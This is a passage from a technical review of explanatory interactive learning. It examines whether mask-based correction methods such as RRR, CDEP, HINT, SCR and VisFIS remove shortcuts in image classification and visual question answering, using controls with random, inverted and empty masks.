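The printed standard deviations are probably too large. For ten of the twelve results with correct masks, the value is the sum of the uncorrected and corrected models' standard deviations. For CDEP on digits, for example, it is 1.1 + 0.7 = 1.8. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is about 1.3 in this example.

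Even with the larger values, CDEP's gains from arbitrary masks are clear. The evidence from empty masks is much weaker. The gains on digits and clothing both lie within one standard deviation of zero, and the rule for five runs given earlier puts their 95% intervals at about −2.1 to 9.1 points and −4.8 to 16.8 points, respectively. Empty masks may therefore have had no effect, although Friedrich and colleagues treat these gains as another sign of trouble.

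On digits, CDEP gained 14.3 points more with arbitrary masks than with empty ones. If it improved the network regardless of the mask, empty masks should have worked just as well. CDEP seems to have needed some marked pixels, but they did not have to be on the square.

RBR's drops in accuracy with arbitrary masks look like the result of failed training runs. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the networks collapsed into random guessing, and the large spread in accuracy supports this. On digits, the drop of 22.1 points left an average accuracy of 56.8%. If two networks scored 10%, which is chance level, and three scored 88%, they would have this average and a standard deviation of about 40. On clothing, four networks at 10% and one at 65% would fit the figures. The $\lambda$ of 100,000 had been chosen for correct masks, and a smaller value might have prevented the collapse. Training was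 fragile in any case, since the researchers had to cap the explanation penalty, mainly for RBR and RRR-G, to stop the gradients from exploding.

Arbitrary masks also improved RRR-G on clothing, by 7.9 points (95% interval about 2.4 to 13.4), or 39% of its total gain. Friedrich and colleagues single out only CDEP and RBR, but this result should be repeated too. The masks lie along the top and bottom edges of the image, which trousers and dresses often reach, so they may be less neutral on clothing than on digits. That would not explain a gain, though, because penalising part of a garment should lower accuracy.

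HINT produced the strangest result. On clothing, marking the whole garment left accuracy unchanged, while marking half of it added 21 points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the shortcut. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* supports the general point. In its image classification experiments, telling a model which features to ignore worked better than telling it which ones to use. But this cannot explain why half-masks helped and whole masks did not, because both are rewards. The low $\lambda$ of 0.1 cannot explain the difference either, because both experiments used it.

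The way the benchmark implements HINT may explain this. The loss compares the whole GradCAM map with the mask, so halving the mask enlarges the area where the map must be blank. This could act as a penalty on much of the image, but the benchmark did not test that. With arbitrary masks, the result on clothing was −3.2 ± 18.2, which did not reveal the problem.

### Possible reasons for CDEP's gain

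The very large $\lambda$ of one million may explain the gain with arbitrary masks. Rieger and colleagues tried no value above 10,000 and still reached 97.2% on DecoyMNIST with correct masks, almost the same as the benchmark's 97.1%. The $\lambda$ values may not be directly comparable, because two implementations can scale the penalty differently. Still, with such a large weight, even a tiny contribution from background pixels could produce a strong penalty and alter the whole network. Repeating the test with arbitrary masks at several values of $\lambda$ would show whether the gain depends on it.

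A strong penalty might also smooth the network, as a plain regulariser does. The training accuracies partly fit this idea. With correct masks on clothing, training accuracy was 89.8% for CDEP and 90.2% for RRR-G, compared with 99.5% for the uncorrected model. The shade of the square alone would allow a perfect score, so both penalties seem to have made it harder to fit the training data. CDEP and RRR-G are also the only two methods that clearly gained from arbitrary masks on clothing. On digits, however, CDEP's training accuracy was 99.3%, and its gain from arbitrary masks was even larger.

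CDEP may also discourage reliance on small areas wherever they are. Rieger and colleagues used it this way on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own colour during training and the colours are inverted in the test set. A single pixel reveals the colour but not the shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels, drawn at random for each batch but more often from places where digits usually have ink. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0% without anyone marking individual images. The shade of a grey square is also a local cue, so penalising any small region might make a network use it less. One difficulty with this explanation is that the arbitrary masks on DecoyMNIST cover plain background, which looks the same in every image.

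The form of the penalty may matter too. Rieger and colleagues apply a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, to the decomposition before penalising it. If the softmax compares the two parts, the penalised quantity for each class is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{\gamma}}$$

Training can reduce this by increasing $\gamma$ as well as by decreasing $\beta$. The penalty would then affect the network's response to the whole image, even with an empty mask, where $\beta$ should be zero. It is not obvious why this would favour the digit over the square.

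In another experiment in the benchmark, Friedrich and colleagues first trained a network without feedback for 50 epochs, until it depended heavily on the squares, and then switched on each correction method. RRR, RRR-G, HINT and CE restored its accuracy, but CDEP and RBR did not. CDEP may therefore prevent a network from learning the shortcut but be unable to remove it later. However, the researchers had trouble training networks when the explanation penalty and the prediction loss differed greatly in size, as they did in this experiment.

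The benchmark does not test any of these explanations. It has no shuffled or inverted masks and no plain regulariser, and it reports arbitrary masks at only one value of $\lambda$ for each dataset.

### A harder version of the digit task

No published study appears to have repeated the test of CDEP with arbitrary masks. The closest is *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, which compares methods on a harder version of DecoyMNIST but uses only correct masks. In that version, a coloured decoy fills one half of each image and the digit fills the other, with the sides swapped at random. The uncorrected model scored 15.1%, CDEP 14.5% and the gradient penalty 72.5%.

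The search for CDEP's $\lambda$ stopped at 1,000, so the result would be consistent with the benchmark's gain depending on an extreme setting. The decoy is also much larger than a corner square, and the researchers attribute the difference from earlier results to its size.

CDEP did help when combined with a method that changes the marked pixels in whatever way most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed images. That method reached 67.6% alone and 84.8% with CDEP. Repeating the combined test with arbitrary masks for CDEP would show whether the 17-point gain depended on the marks.

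### Scoring explanations as well as accuracy

A rise in test accuracy can only reveal that a method has dealt with a shortcut if the test set breaks that shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also propose a wrong-reason score, which measures how much of the shortcut an attribution map highlights. The calculation sets negative attributions to zero, scales the rest to between 0 and 1, and counts the marked pixels above a threshold:

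$$\text{wrong-reason score}=\frac{\text{marked pixels with attribution above }\alpha}{\text{all marked pixels}}$$

The threshold $\alpha$ can be the average attribution over the whole test set. If 4 of the 16 pixels in a grey square exceed it, the score is 25%. Lower is better, but a network that scores zero may still depend on another shortcut that nobody has marked.

These are the scores on DecoyMNIST, in percent, after training with correct masks:

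| Method | Input gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| CE | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

RRR scores best under input gradients and RRR-G scores best under GradCAM. Each method is trained with a penalty on maps from that same explainer, and Friedrich and colleagues call the result overfitting to the explainer. A penalty can stop one explainer from highlighting the square while another still highlights it, so testing a method only with its own explainer will overstate how well it works. CE lowers all three scores without training against any explainer, so this overfitting doesn't account for every reduction.

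Across the six methods, three explainers and three datasets, 5 of the 54 scores were higher after correction than the uncorrected model's. One of them was HINT's GradCAM score on digits, even though HINT trains on GradCAM maps. HINT rewards attributions on the digit, so it doesn't necessarily remove them from the square.

In a follow-up, *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (XIL is short for explanatory interactive learning), Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) penalised several kinds of attribution at once, each with its own $\lambda$. Combining RRR and RRR-G on DecoyMNIST brought the score to 0.0% under input gradients, 3.1% under GradCAM and 29.6% under LIME. Adding RBR lowered the LIME score only to 27.9%. Accuracy was 98.3% with all three penalties and 98.8% with RRR alone.

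On DecoyMNIST, the high scores that remain after correction with a single explainer are doubtful evidence that the model still relies on wrong reasons, though the follow-up interprets them that way. On test images where the shade is useless, RRR was as accurate as a network trained without squares. CE did equally well, but LIME still highlighted 36.9% of the square. Much of that score may come from LIME itself rather than from dependence on the shortcut.

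The benchmark reports a score of 11.9% for HINT under input gradients on DecoyMNIST, but Friedrich and colleagues report 21.9% in the follow-up, with the same standard deviation. One of these is probably a misprint. If 21.9% is correct, HINT barely improved on the uncorrected model.

CDEP has the highest score of the four penalty methods under all three explainers, although its accuracy on digits is close to that of the other three. This fits the suspicion that its gain does not come mainly from suppressing the square. A more direct test would be to measure the scores after training with arbitrary masks. If they were as low as with correct masks, the content of the masks would not have affected the explanations either.

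### Lower scores without higher accuracy on skin lesions

The wrong-reason score also measures how much the attributions shrank on ISIC19, the 2019 release of the skin-lesion images, where no method raised accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues used two test sets with the same malignant images. The benign images had no coloured patches in one set and at least one patch each in the other.

| Method | GradCAM wrong-reason score (%) | Accuracy without patches (%) | Accuracy with patches (%) |
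|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 35.2 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
| RRR | 27.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| RRR-G | 0.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| RBR | 28.5 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
| CDEP | 5.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| HINT | 22.0 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
| CE | 36.6 | 87.5 | 92.6 |

Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the methods are useful even when accuracy does not improve, but a lower score only proves that the attribution map has changed. RRR-G removed almost all of the GradCAM attribution from the patches, yet its accuracy on images without patches remained at 88.4%. The network may have stopped using the patches and switched to another shortcut, such as the dark corners. Or it may have learned to produce a GradCAM map with little attribution on the patches while still using them.

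The difference between the two test sets is some evidence that the networks still used the patches. All the models did better when the benign images had patches, and with RRR the gap grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points, although its score under input gradients halved. But benign images with patches may be easier to classify. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* also suggests this and notes that its patch images consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale. Pasting patches into malignant images, as Nauta and colleagues did, would distinguish between the two explanations.

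Friedrich and colleagues ran the experiments with incomplete, arbitrary and empty masks only on the digits and clothing, because they suspected further shortcuts in ISIC19. They therefore observed CDEP's failure only with a planted square and one small network, and the benchmark has no corresponding test on real photographs.

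## Human and random image regions in visual question answering

Shrestha and colleagues ran a fuller set of controls on real photographs, with marks made by people. Their task was visual question answering (VQA), in which a model is given a photograph and a question such as "What is the man eating?" and picks an answer from a fixed list of more than a thousand. They tested two correction methods, HINT and SCR. Both raised accuracy by eight or nine percentage points with human marks, and by about the same amount with inverted and random marks.

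### Guessing the answer from the question

Wu and Mooney (2019) point out in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* that about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". A model can therefore learn to answer "tennis" to any question that begins that way. Since this shortcut is in the question, people can't mark it as irrelevant in the image. HINT and SCR instead reward the model for using regions that people marked as relevant, in the hope that the model will rely less on the wording.

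The VQA-CP dataset ("VQA under changing priors") tests for this shortcut. It contains the questions of an earlier dataset, VQA v2, grouped by their first few words and their answer, with each group assigned to either the training set or the test set. The most common answer to "what sport" might then be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that has only learned which answers are common in training will do badly.

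Most of the experiments use a network called UpDn ("bottom-up top-down"). An object detector picks out 36 regions of the photograph and describes each with 2,048 numbers. UpDn weights the regions by their relevance to the question, combines them with an encoding of the question, and scores each candidate answer between 0 and 1. The features a person marks are therefore whole regions, not pixels. In Wu and Mooney's comparison, UpDn's accuracy was 63.5% on VQA v2 and 39.7% on VQA-CP.

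### How HINT and SCR use the marked regions

The marks for HINT come from an experiment in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened the parts they needed to answer the question. Selvaraju and colleagues turn the resulting attention map into a score for each region $k$:

$$s_k=\frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k)+E_{\text{out}}(k)}$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average values of the map inside and outside the region's box. A region that attracted as much attention as the rest of the picture scores 0.5. The network's own score for a region is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region. HINT penalises the network when the two scores rank the regions differently. On VQA-CP, it raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%.

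Training the network's attention weights on the same human maps left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to faithfulness. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two lists are ordered.)

SCR, short for self-critical reasoning, does not need a full ranking. It starts from a small set $I$ of regions, normally six, that should include the evidence for the answer. Write $S(a,v)$ for the sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $v$, again computed from gradients, and $a^*$ for the correct answer. The first part of the penalty is

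$$L_{\text{infl}}=\min_{i\in I}\;\sum_{j\notin I}\max\big(S(a^*,v_j)-S(a^*,v_i),\,0\big)$$

This is zero when at least one region in the set influences the correct answer as much as every region outside it.

The second part deals with wrong answers. In one of Wu and Mooney's examples, UpDn answered "hot dog" to the question about what the man was eating, because hot dogs were common in the training data, even though the region it relied on showed a banana. A method that only strengthens the link between the banana and the correct answer leaves the link to "hot dog" in place. SCR therefore finds the region $v^*$ in the set that matters most for the correct answer and penalises wrong answers that depend on it:

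$$L_{\text{crit}}=\sum_{a\in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a,v^*)-S(a^*,v^*)\big)$$

$B$ contains up to five wrong answers that the network currently scores above the correct one. The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms of the correct answer, such as "cattle" for "cow".

Wu and Mooney tried three ways of choosing the set. Human attention maps gave an accuracy of 49.2%, and written explanations, from which a program extracted the nouns and matched them to detected objects, gave 49.5%. The third way used only the nouns in the question and its answer, with no extra human annotation. It reached 48.5%, achieving about 90% of the best gain. These automatic sets were useful, since they contained over half of the objects in the sets derived from people, but the result already suggested that the human contribution was small.

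### The same gain from inverted and random marks

Shrestha and colleagues first trained UpDn in the ordinary way, then continued training with HINT or SCR on the questions that had human annotations. HINT used the attention maps, and SCR used the written explanations. The controls used inverted scores, fixed random scores, and random scores redrawn every epoch. All accuracies are averages over five runs.

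Accuracy on VQA-CP, in percent:

| Marks | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (uncorrected) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

HINT gains 8.1 points in total and its controls gain 7.9 to 8.0, so worthless marks reproduce 98% or 99% of the gain. For SCR, they reproduce all of it. The inverted arm is the strongest evidence against the usual account of these methods, because it penalises the network for ranking the regions as people did.

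In the Welch tests described earlier, no two kinds of marks differed significantly, but every arm differed from the uncorrected model, with p-values that round to zero. The averages for each method also lie within 0.2 points of each other, so any benefit from human marks on this test is probably small.

Two models can have the same accuracy but be right about different questions. Shrestha and colleagues therefore measured how often two models agreed, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. For HINT, the model trained on human marks agreed with the control models on 90% to 92% of the questions, and with the uncorrected model on 84%. The researchers conclude that the models do not work in fundamentally different ways. However, the two models trained on random regions agreed with each other on 97% of the questions, so human marks did change some answers, but did not make more of them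 correct overall.

### A regulariser that needs no marks

Training accuracy fell in every corrected arm, by 8 to 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the methods work by making the network forget which answers are common in training. To test this idea, they used the plain regulariser mentioned earlier, which pushes every answer's score towards zero:

$$L=\text{BCE}(p,a)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(p,0)$$

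Here $p$ contains the network's scores for all the answers, $a$ contains the target scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for this task. The first term raises the score of the correct answer, and the second lowers the scores of all the answers.

This reached 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, 48.5% when the 1% changed every epoch, and 48.2% when applied to all of them. The best version gained 8.8 points, more than HINT and almost as much as SCR. Training accuracy also fell less, to 78.0%.

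Pushing every score down can weaken a habit because the push is strongest on the answers that the network already favours. If $z$ is the raw score behind $p$, the derivative of the second term with respect to $z$ is $\lambda p$. If the network gives "no" a score of 0.7 and "yes" a score of 0.3, the raw score for "no" initially falls more than twice as fast. But if training continued until the fit was perfect, every score would shrink by the same factor, $1/(1+\lambda)$, and "no" would still have the higher score. The gain therefore probably depends on stopping early, and Shrestha and colleagues report the accuracy after eight epochs.

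All the HINT arms continued training on the same annotated questions, and no arm did so with the ordinary loss alone. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, note that the answers to these questions happen to be distributed more like those in the test set. Some of the gain shared by all the arms could therefore come from the choice of questions. But the regulariser achieved a similar gain on a random 1% of the data, and training the attention weights on the human maps achieved none, even though it also used the annotated questions.

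Another possible explanation for that failure of attention training is that it changes fewer layers. HINT's loss alters every layer of the network, while a loss on the attention weights leaves the later layers unchanged. If the gain comes from disrupting what the network has learned about common answers, changing more layers may work better.

### Why VQA-CP rewards forgetting

Suppose 80% of the questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "no" in training, but only 20% do in the test. A network that always answers "no" scores 80% in training and 20% in the test. If it switches to answering "yes" or "no" at random, it scores 50% on both. Its test accuracy rises by 30 points even though it still doesn't use the images.

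The real dataset is close to this example. Teney and colleagues, including all three researchers who ran the study with random marks, found that answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. They built a program that ignores the photograph, uses only the first few words of the question, and guesses at random, giving more weight to answers that were rarer in training. It got 83% of the yes/no questions and 49% of the number questions right, better than any published method at the time. On the remaining questions, which have many possible answers, it scored almost zero. They also ran UpDn and always rejected its top-scoring answer, which raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 43% to 82%.

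VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers had used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This favours settings that best reverse the training frequencies. The usual safeguard was to retrain the method on VQA v2 and check that accuracy did not fall, but answers in that dataset are more balanced, so reversing frequencies lowers accuracy much less.

Teney and colleagues instead held back 8,000 training questions to test the same model when the frequencies did not change. They tried a regulariser that pairs each question with the wrong photograph and trains the network to give the correct answer a low score. With one setting, it raised test accuracy from 38.8% to 55.4%, but accuracy on the held-back questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. They recommend ignoring yes/no and number questions when comparing methods on VQA-CP.

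The results of Shrestha and colleagues look different when split in this way:

| Arm | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human marks | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, redrawn random marks | 67.1 | 13.9 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human marks | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, inverted marks | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| SCR, redrawn random marks | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
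| Zero-answer regulariser, fixed 1% | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

Almost all of the improvement is on yes/no questions. These make up just under 30% of the test set, judging by how the accuracies for the three question types combine into the overall figures, so SCR's 29-point rise on them accounts for about 8.5 of its 9 points. "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common in the test set, so a network that answers "no" less often will score higher. The methods barely improve accuracy on counting questions, which should benefit most from using the right objects.

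Despite the equal totals, human and random marks did better on different types of question. On the "other" questions, SCR scored 2.9 points more with human marks than with redrawn random ones. Random marks made up the difference on yes/no questions, perhaps because they disrupted the model's old habits more thoroughly. The content of the marks may therefore have mattered on the questions that are harder to guess. But on the "other" questions, SCR with human marks beat the uncorrected model by only 0.8 points, and the zero-answer regulariser did almost as well without any marks. The breakdown has no standard deviations, so even the 2.9-point difference is uncertain.

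### Better grounding without more correct answers

Human marks did have some effect on which regions the networks used. Shrestha and colleagues measured this with a score called CPIG, for "correctly predicted but improperly grounded":

$$\text{CPIG}=\frac{\text{correct answers with improper grounding}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

An answer is improperly grounded if the region that most influenced it is not among the three that people found most relevant. With human marks, the percentage of correct answers that were improperly grounded (CPIG) was 70.2% for HINT and 80.2% for SCR. Both methods had a higher CPIG with worthless marks, so the human marks improved grounding.

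Even after the improvement, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's depended mainly on a region that people considered important. A region picked at random from the 36 would be among people's top three about 8% of the time. The networks therefore did better than chance, but in most cases the human marks had not made them reason from the evidence.

Rank correlations between the networks' scores and the human scores suggest that HINT enforced its ranking only weakly. The correlation was 0.01 for the uncorrected model and 0.10 after HINT with human marks. With inverted marks, it was about zero, when it should have been clearly negative. With random marks, it rose to between 0.05 and 0.06, even though those marks contained no information about what people had looked at. More strangely still, SCR gave a higher correlation with inverted marks (0.06) than with human marks (0.03).

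People may still trust such a model more. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied HINT to a captioning network and showed 42 online workers heat maps from the versions with and without it. The workers found the HINT version more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the original in 33.1%. Both maps explained the same correct caption, so the workers were judging only the maps. HINT had hardly changed the quality of the captions.

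### VisFIS and the need for two baselines

In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) aimed to build a method for the same task that would pass the random-marks control. Their method, visual feature importance supervision, adds four objectives to the ordinary prediction loss. In what follows, $x_e$ is an image in which only the important regions are visible, $x_u$ is one in which only the unimportant regions are visible, and $f$ is the network. The program hides a region by replacing all the numbers that describe it with −1.

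- Sufficiency trains the network to give the correct answer $y$ from the important regions alone, with the loss $\text{CrossEnt}(f(x_e),y)$.
- Uncertainty trains it to spread its probability evenly over all answers when it can see only unimportant regions. The loss is $\text{KL}(\text{Unif},f(x_u))$, which measures how far the output is from an even spread.
- Invariance penalises the total size of the attributions on unimportant regions, $\lVert\tilde e_u\rVert_1$.
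- Alignment rewards attributions that are similar to the human scores across the whole image.

HINT and SCR correct the network only through its attributions. The first two objectives of VisFIS instead train it on altered images with specified outputs, so they do not depend on whether an attribution is faithful.

Ying and colleagues used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, with exact program-generated masks of the relevant objects. GQA has real photographs and identifies the relevant objects from detailed annotations of each scene. Only VQA-HAT uses human attention maps, which come from people who sharpened blurred photographs. For each dataset, the researchers created an out-of-distribution test set in which the answer frequencies differ from those in training. They chose their settings on ordinary validation data and left yes/no and number questions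 out of VQA-HAT. These two choices avoid the main problems with VQA-CP.

The table gives the accuracy of UpDn on the out-of-distribution test sets, in percent:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random hiding, no marks | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
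| VisFIS with random marks | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS gained 7.0 points with correct marks and lost 3.5 with random ones, so the feedback-specific gain is 10.5 points. The pattern is the same on the other two datasets. HINT and SCR never clearly beat the better of the two baselines without marks, which fits the earlier evidence that their gains on VQA-CP came from that dataset's unusual answer frequencies.

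The 10.5-point difference overstates what the annotations contributed, because random masks are harmful in this method. A random mask may hide the object that the question is about, yet the sufficiency objective still trains the network to give the correct answer. The uncertainty objective may also train the network to be unsure when that object is visible. The masks stay the same throughout training, so the network can memorise these bad examples. The comparison therefore shows only that correct masks are better than misleading ones.

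The baseline with random hiding tests a different explanation for the gain. It hides a new random selection of regions each time and trains the network to answer correctly from the rest. This is a common way to make a network less dependent on any single feature, and it requires no annotations. On CLEVR-XAI, it gained 2.3 points, about a third of VisFIS's 7-point gain. The remaining 4.7 points (95% interval about 3.3 to 6.1) are a better estimate of what the marks added than the full 7. The random arm is still needed because those 4.7 points could come from the additional loss terms, regardless of which regions are marked.

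Ying and colleagues also randomised the marks for one objective at a time, leaving the other three with correct marks. Accuracy on CLEVR-XAI was 43.78% with all marks correct. It fell to 36.70% with random marks for sufficiency, 39.58% for alignment and 41.87% for uncertainty, but rose slightly to 44.20% for invariance. VisFIS as a whole passes the control, but its invariance term, which closely resembles the penalties on irrelevant features in RRR and similar methods, does not seem to require correct marks.

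The benefit was smaller with LXMERT, a larger network already trained on many images and texts. On CLEVR-XAI, its out-of-distribution accuracy was 73.76% without correction, 74.83% with VisFIS and 71.81% with random marks. VisFIS's gain of 1.1 points is statistically significant but small. UpDn and LXMERT date from 2018 and 2019 and receive a photograph as a list of detected objects, so neither result is strong evidence of how the control would turn out on current vision-language models.

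The gains were also largest where the marks were most exact. On VQA-HAT, the only one of the three datasets with marks made by people, VisFIS scored 1.9 points higher than random hiding. The datasets also differ in their amount of training data and type of question, so the quality of the marks may not explain the larger gains.

### When plausible explanations go with correct answers

Ying and colleagues compared many UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI and found only a weak correlation (0.14 ± 0.19) between accuracy and plausibility, which is how well a model's explanations agree with people's. VisFIS was more accurate than the uncorrected model, but its explanations were less plausible, with an average rank correlation with the human scores of 0.23 compared with 0.29. These results give little support to the usual argument for these methods, which is that they improve accuracy by making explanations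 more plausible.

They then divided about four million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was. One test of faithfulness keeps only the regions the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model remains as confident in its answer. The other removes those regions and checks whether its confidence drops. Among the most faithful explanations, plausibility was closely related to accuracy. The model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation fully agreed with the human scores, and about 12.5% when it disagreed most. Among the least faithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

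This finding makes sense if a faithful explanation shows which objects the model used, since a model is much more likely to answer correctly when it uses the right ones. An unfaithful explanation may highlight the right objects even when the model used something else. The finding is a correlation and does not prove that making faithful explanations more plausible would raise accuracy.

Explanation scores are also not a good substitute for testing a model on new data. Ying and colleagues tried to predict each model's out-of-distribution accuracy from measurements on ordinary test data. Accuracy on the ordinary data alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding three scores for whether the model used the right regions lowered the correlation to 0.852.

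### Marks on objects that the network cannot see

A second reply to Shrestha and colleagues is that the information the network receives about a marked region may be wrong or incomplete. A person marks a place in a photograph, but UpDn receives only the object detector's output for that place. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a mark on the cow trains the network to answer "cow" from features that describe a horse. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the detected features contained all the relevant information for only 30% of their training questions from GQA.

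Transferring the marks to detected regions adds further errors. The usual method treats a region as relevant if it overlaps enough with the marked place, regardless of what the detector found there. Reich and Schultz counted an average of 5.4 relevant regions per question with this method, but only 2.6 when the object's name and attributes also had to match, so more than half of the supposedly relevant regions were irrelevant.

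To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the usual 2,048 numbers with features that encode an object's name, attributes and position, which let them check what each region contained. For training, they corrected wrong objects and added missing ones. They left the detector's errors in the test images, but also reported results for the roughly one in four test questions that had all the relevant information present.

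The table shows how much each method improved UpDn on those questions in the out-of-distribution test, compared with an uncorrected model trained on the same features:

| Method | Original features, marks matched by place | Corrected features, marks matched by place | Corrected features, marks matched by content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention training | −0.67 | +1.45 | +3.63 |
| HINT | −1.09 | +0.89 | +1.63 |
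| SCR | +0.21 | +1.38 | +1.80 |
| VisFIS | +1.68 | +3.86 | +6.30 |

All four methods did better with cleaner data. The last two columns are the most relevant to the dispute because they use the same features and differ only in the accuracy of the marks. More accurate marks added 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for attention training, but less than a point for HINT and SCR. This suggests that VisFIS and attention training use the content of the marks.

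These results weaken the case for concluding from the random-marks experiment that marking regions can never help a VQA model. Human marks may have done no better than random ones partly because so many of them pointed to the wrong information. But the results do not rebut the explanation of the gains on VQA-CP. If noisy marks gave the network little information about which regions matter, something else must have produced the 8-point improvement. Reich and Schultz also did not include an arm with random marks, so HINT's 1.6-point gain on corrected features, and part of the larger gains, could still be a regularisation effect.

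Much of the improvement in their experiment came from correcting the training features rather than from the marks. This raised the accuracy of the uncorrected model on the same questions from 55.9% to 62.5%, a larger gain than VisFIS then added. The corrections relied on complete annotations of every scene, which are rarely available. With LXMERT and corrected features, VisFIS still helped, but HINT lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. On VQA-HAT, where the annotations are much sparser, cleaner marks did not consistently help.

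### A test that requires looking at the picture

Even an out-of-distribution test may not require a model to use the right part of the image. Reich and Schultz (2024) checked this for several such tests, including VQA-CP, in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*. The UpDn model answered 36% of the VQA-CP questions correctly with bad grounding and 14% correctly with good grounding. Accuracy on this test can therefore change even if the model uses the image no better or worse than before.

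They propose a stricter test based on GQA. It takes a question about an object, whose answer is, say, "cat", and changes the object's features so that the correct answer becomes "dog" or "bird". The question stays the same, so its wording gives no clue to the change. UpDn scored 16% on the altered questions, and fewer than 4% of all its answers were both correct and badly grounded. After training on corrected features, without any marks, it scored 64%. A network cannot do well on this test merely by no longer favouring common answers, so repeating the comparison of human, inverted and random marks with this test would give a much clearer result than VQA-CP can.

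## Gradient penalties on images and the effect of smoothing

In the VQA experiments, a regulariser that needed no marks raised accuracy about as much as random marks did. Smoothing, which makes a network less sensitive to every pixel, could similarly raise accuracy in image classifiers trained with gradient penalties. These penalties often smooth the whole network even when the masks are correct, so part of the gain may come from smoothing rather than from the person's marks.

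### What random masks penalise

Masks that select each pixel at random with probability $p$ act, on average, like a plain gradient penalty of strength $\lambda p$ on every pixel, as the earlier calculation showed. The selections need not be independent, so a randomly placed square gives the same average if it covers every pixel equally often. Over many steps, training with redrawn masks resembles training with a plain gradient penalty, plus some noise from the draws.

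That plain penalty is the matching control without feedback. In the digit benchmark, the grey square covers 16 of 784 pixels, so $p$ is about 0.02, and RRR's $\lambda$ of 10 corresponds to a plain penalty of about 0.2. A plain penalty of 10 would be 49 times too strong and could make the control look worse than it is.

A simple example shows how smoothing could weaken a shortcut without anyone marking it. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient is the list of weights. A grey square of 16 pixels and a digit of 100 equally bright pixels both predict the label perfectly. The model could fit the labels with the square alone, but the sum of squared weights is smallest when all 116 pixels have the same weight. The square then contributes only 14% of the score. If the shortcut filled half the image, or 392 pixels, it would contribute 80%. Smoothing may therefore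 help against small shortcuts but do harm with large ones. CDEP's results fit this pattern, although it is not a gradient penalty. It gained from arbitrary masks on corner squares and failed on half-image decoys even with correct masks.

The argument weakens if the masks stay fixed, because a large network can memorise them. It can then have small gradients at exactly the marked pixels of each training image, which lowers the penalty without making the network smooth.

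The effect of random masks also weakens if the method normalises its attributions. If it rescales them so that their squares add up to 1, the average penalty is $\lambda p$ for any network, so random masks don't push training in any consistent direction. If it divides them by the largest attribution, the average penalty is lowest when a single pixel dominates, which could even favour a small shortcut.

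None of the five image studies below trained a network with fully random masks. The evidence on smoothing comes from their other comparisons, some of which were not intended as controls.

### Flat at the training images and curved between them

Even a correct mask may not work without smoothing, because a gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes around one image. One example is the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\cos(2\pi x_2)$, where $x_2$ is the shortcut and is a whole number in every training example. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero at every training point, so the gradient penalty is zero, but moving $x_2$ by 0.5 from any of these points changes the output by 2.

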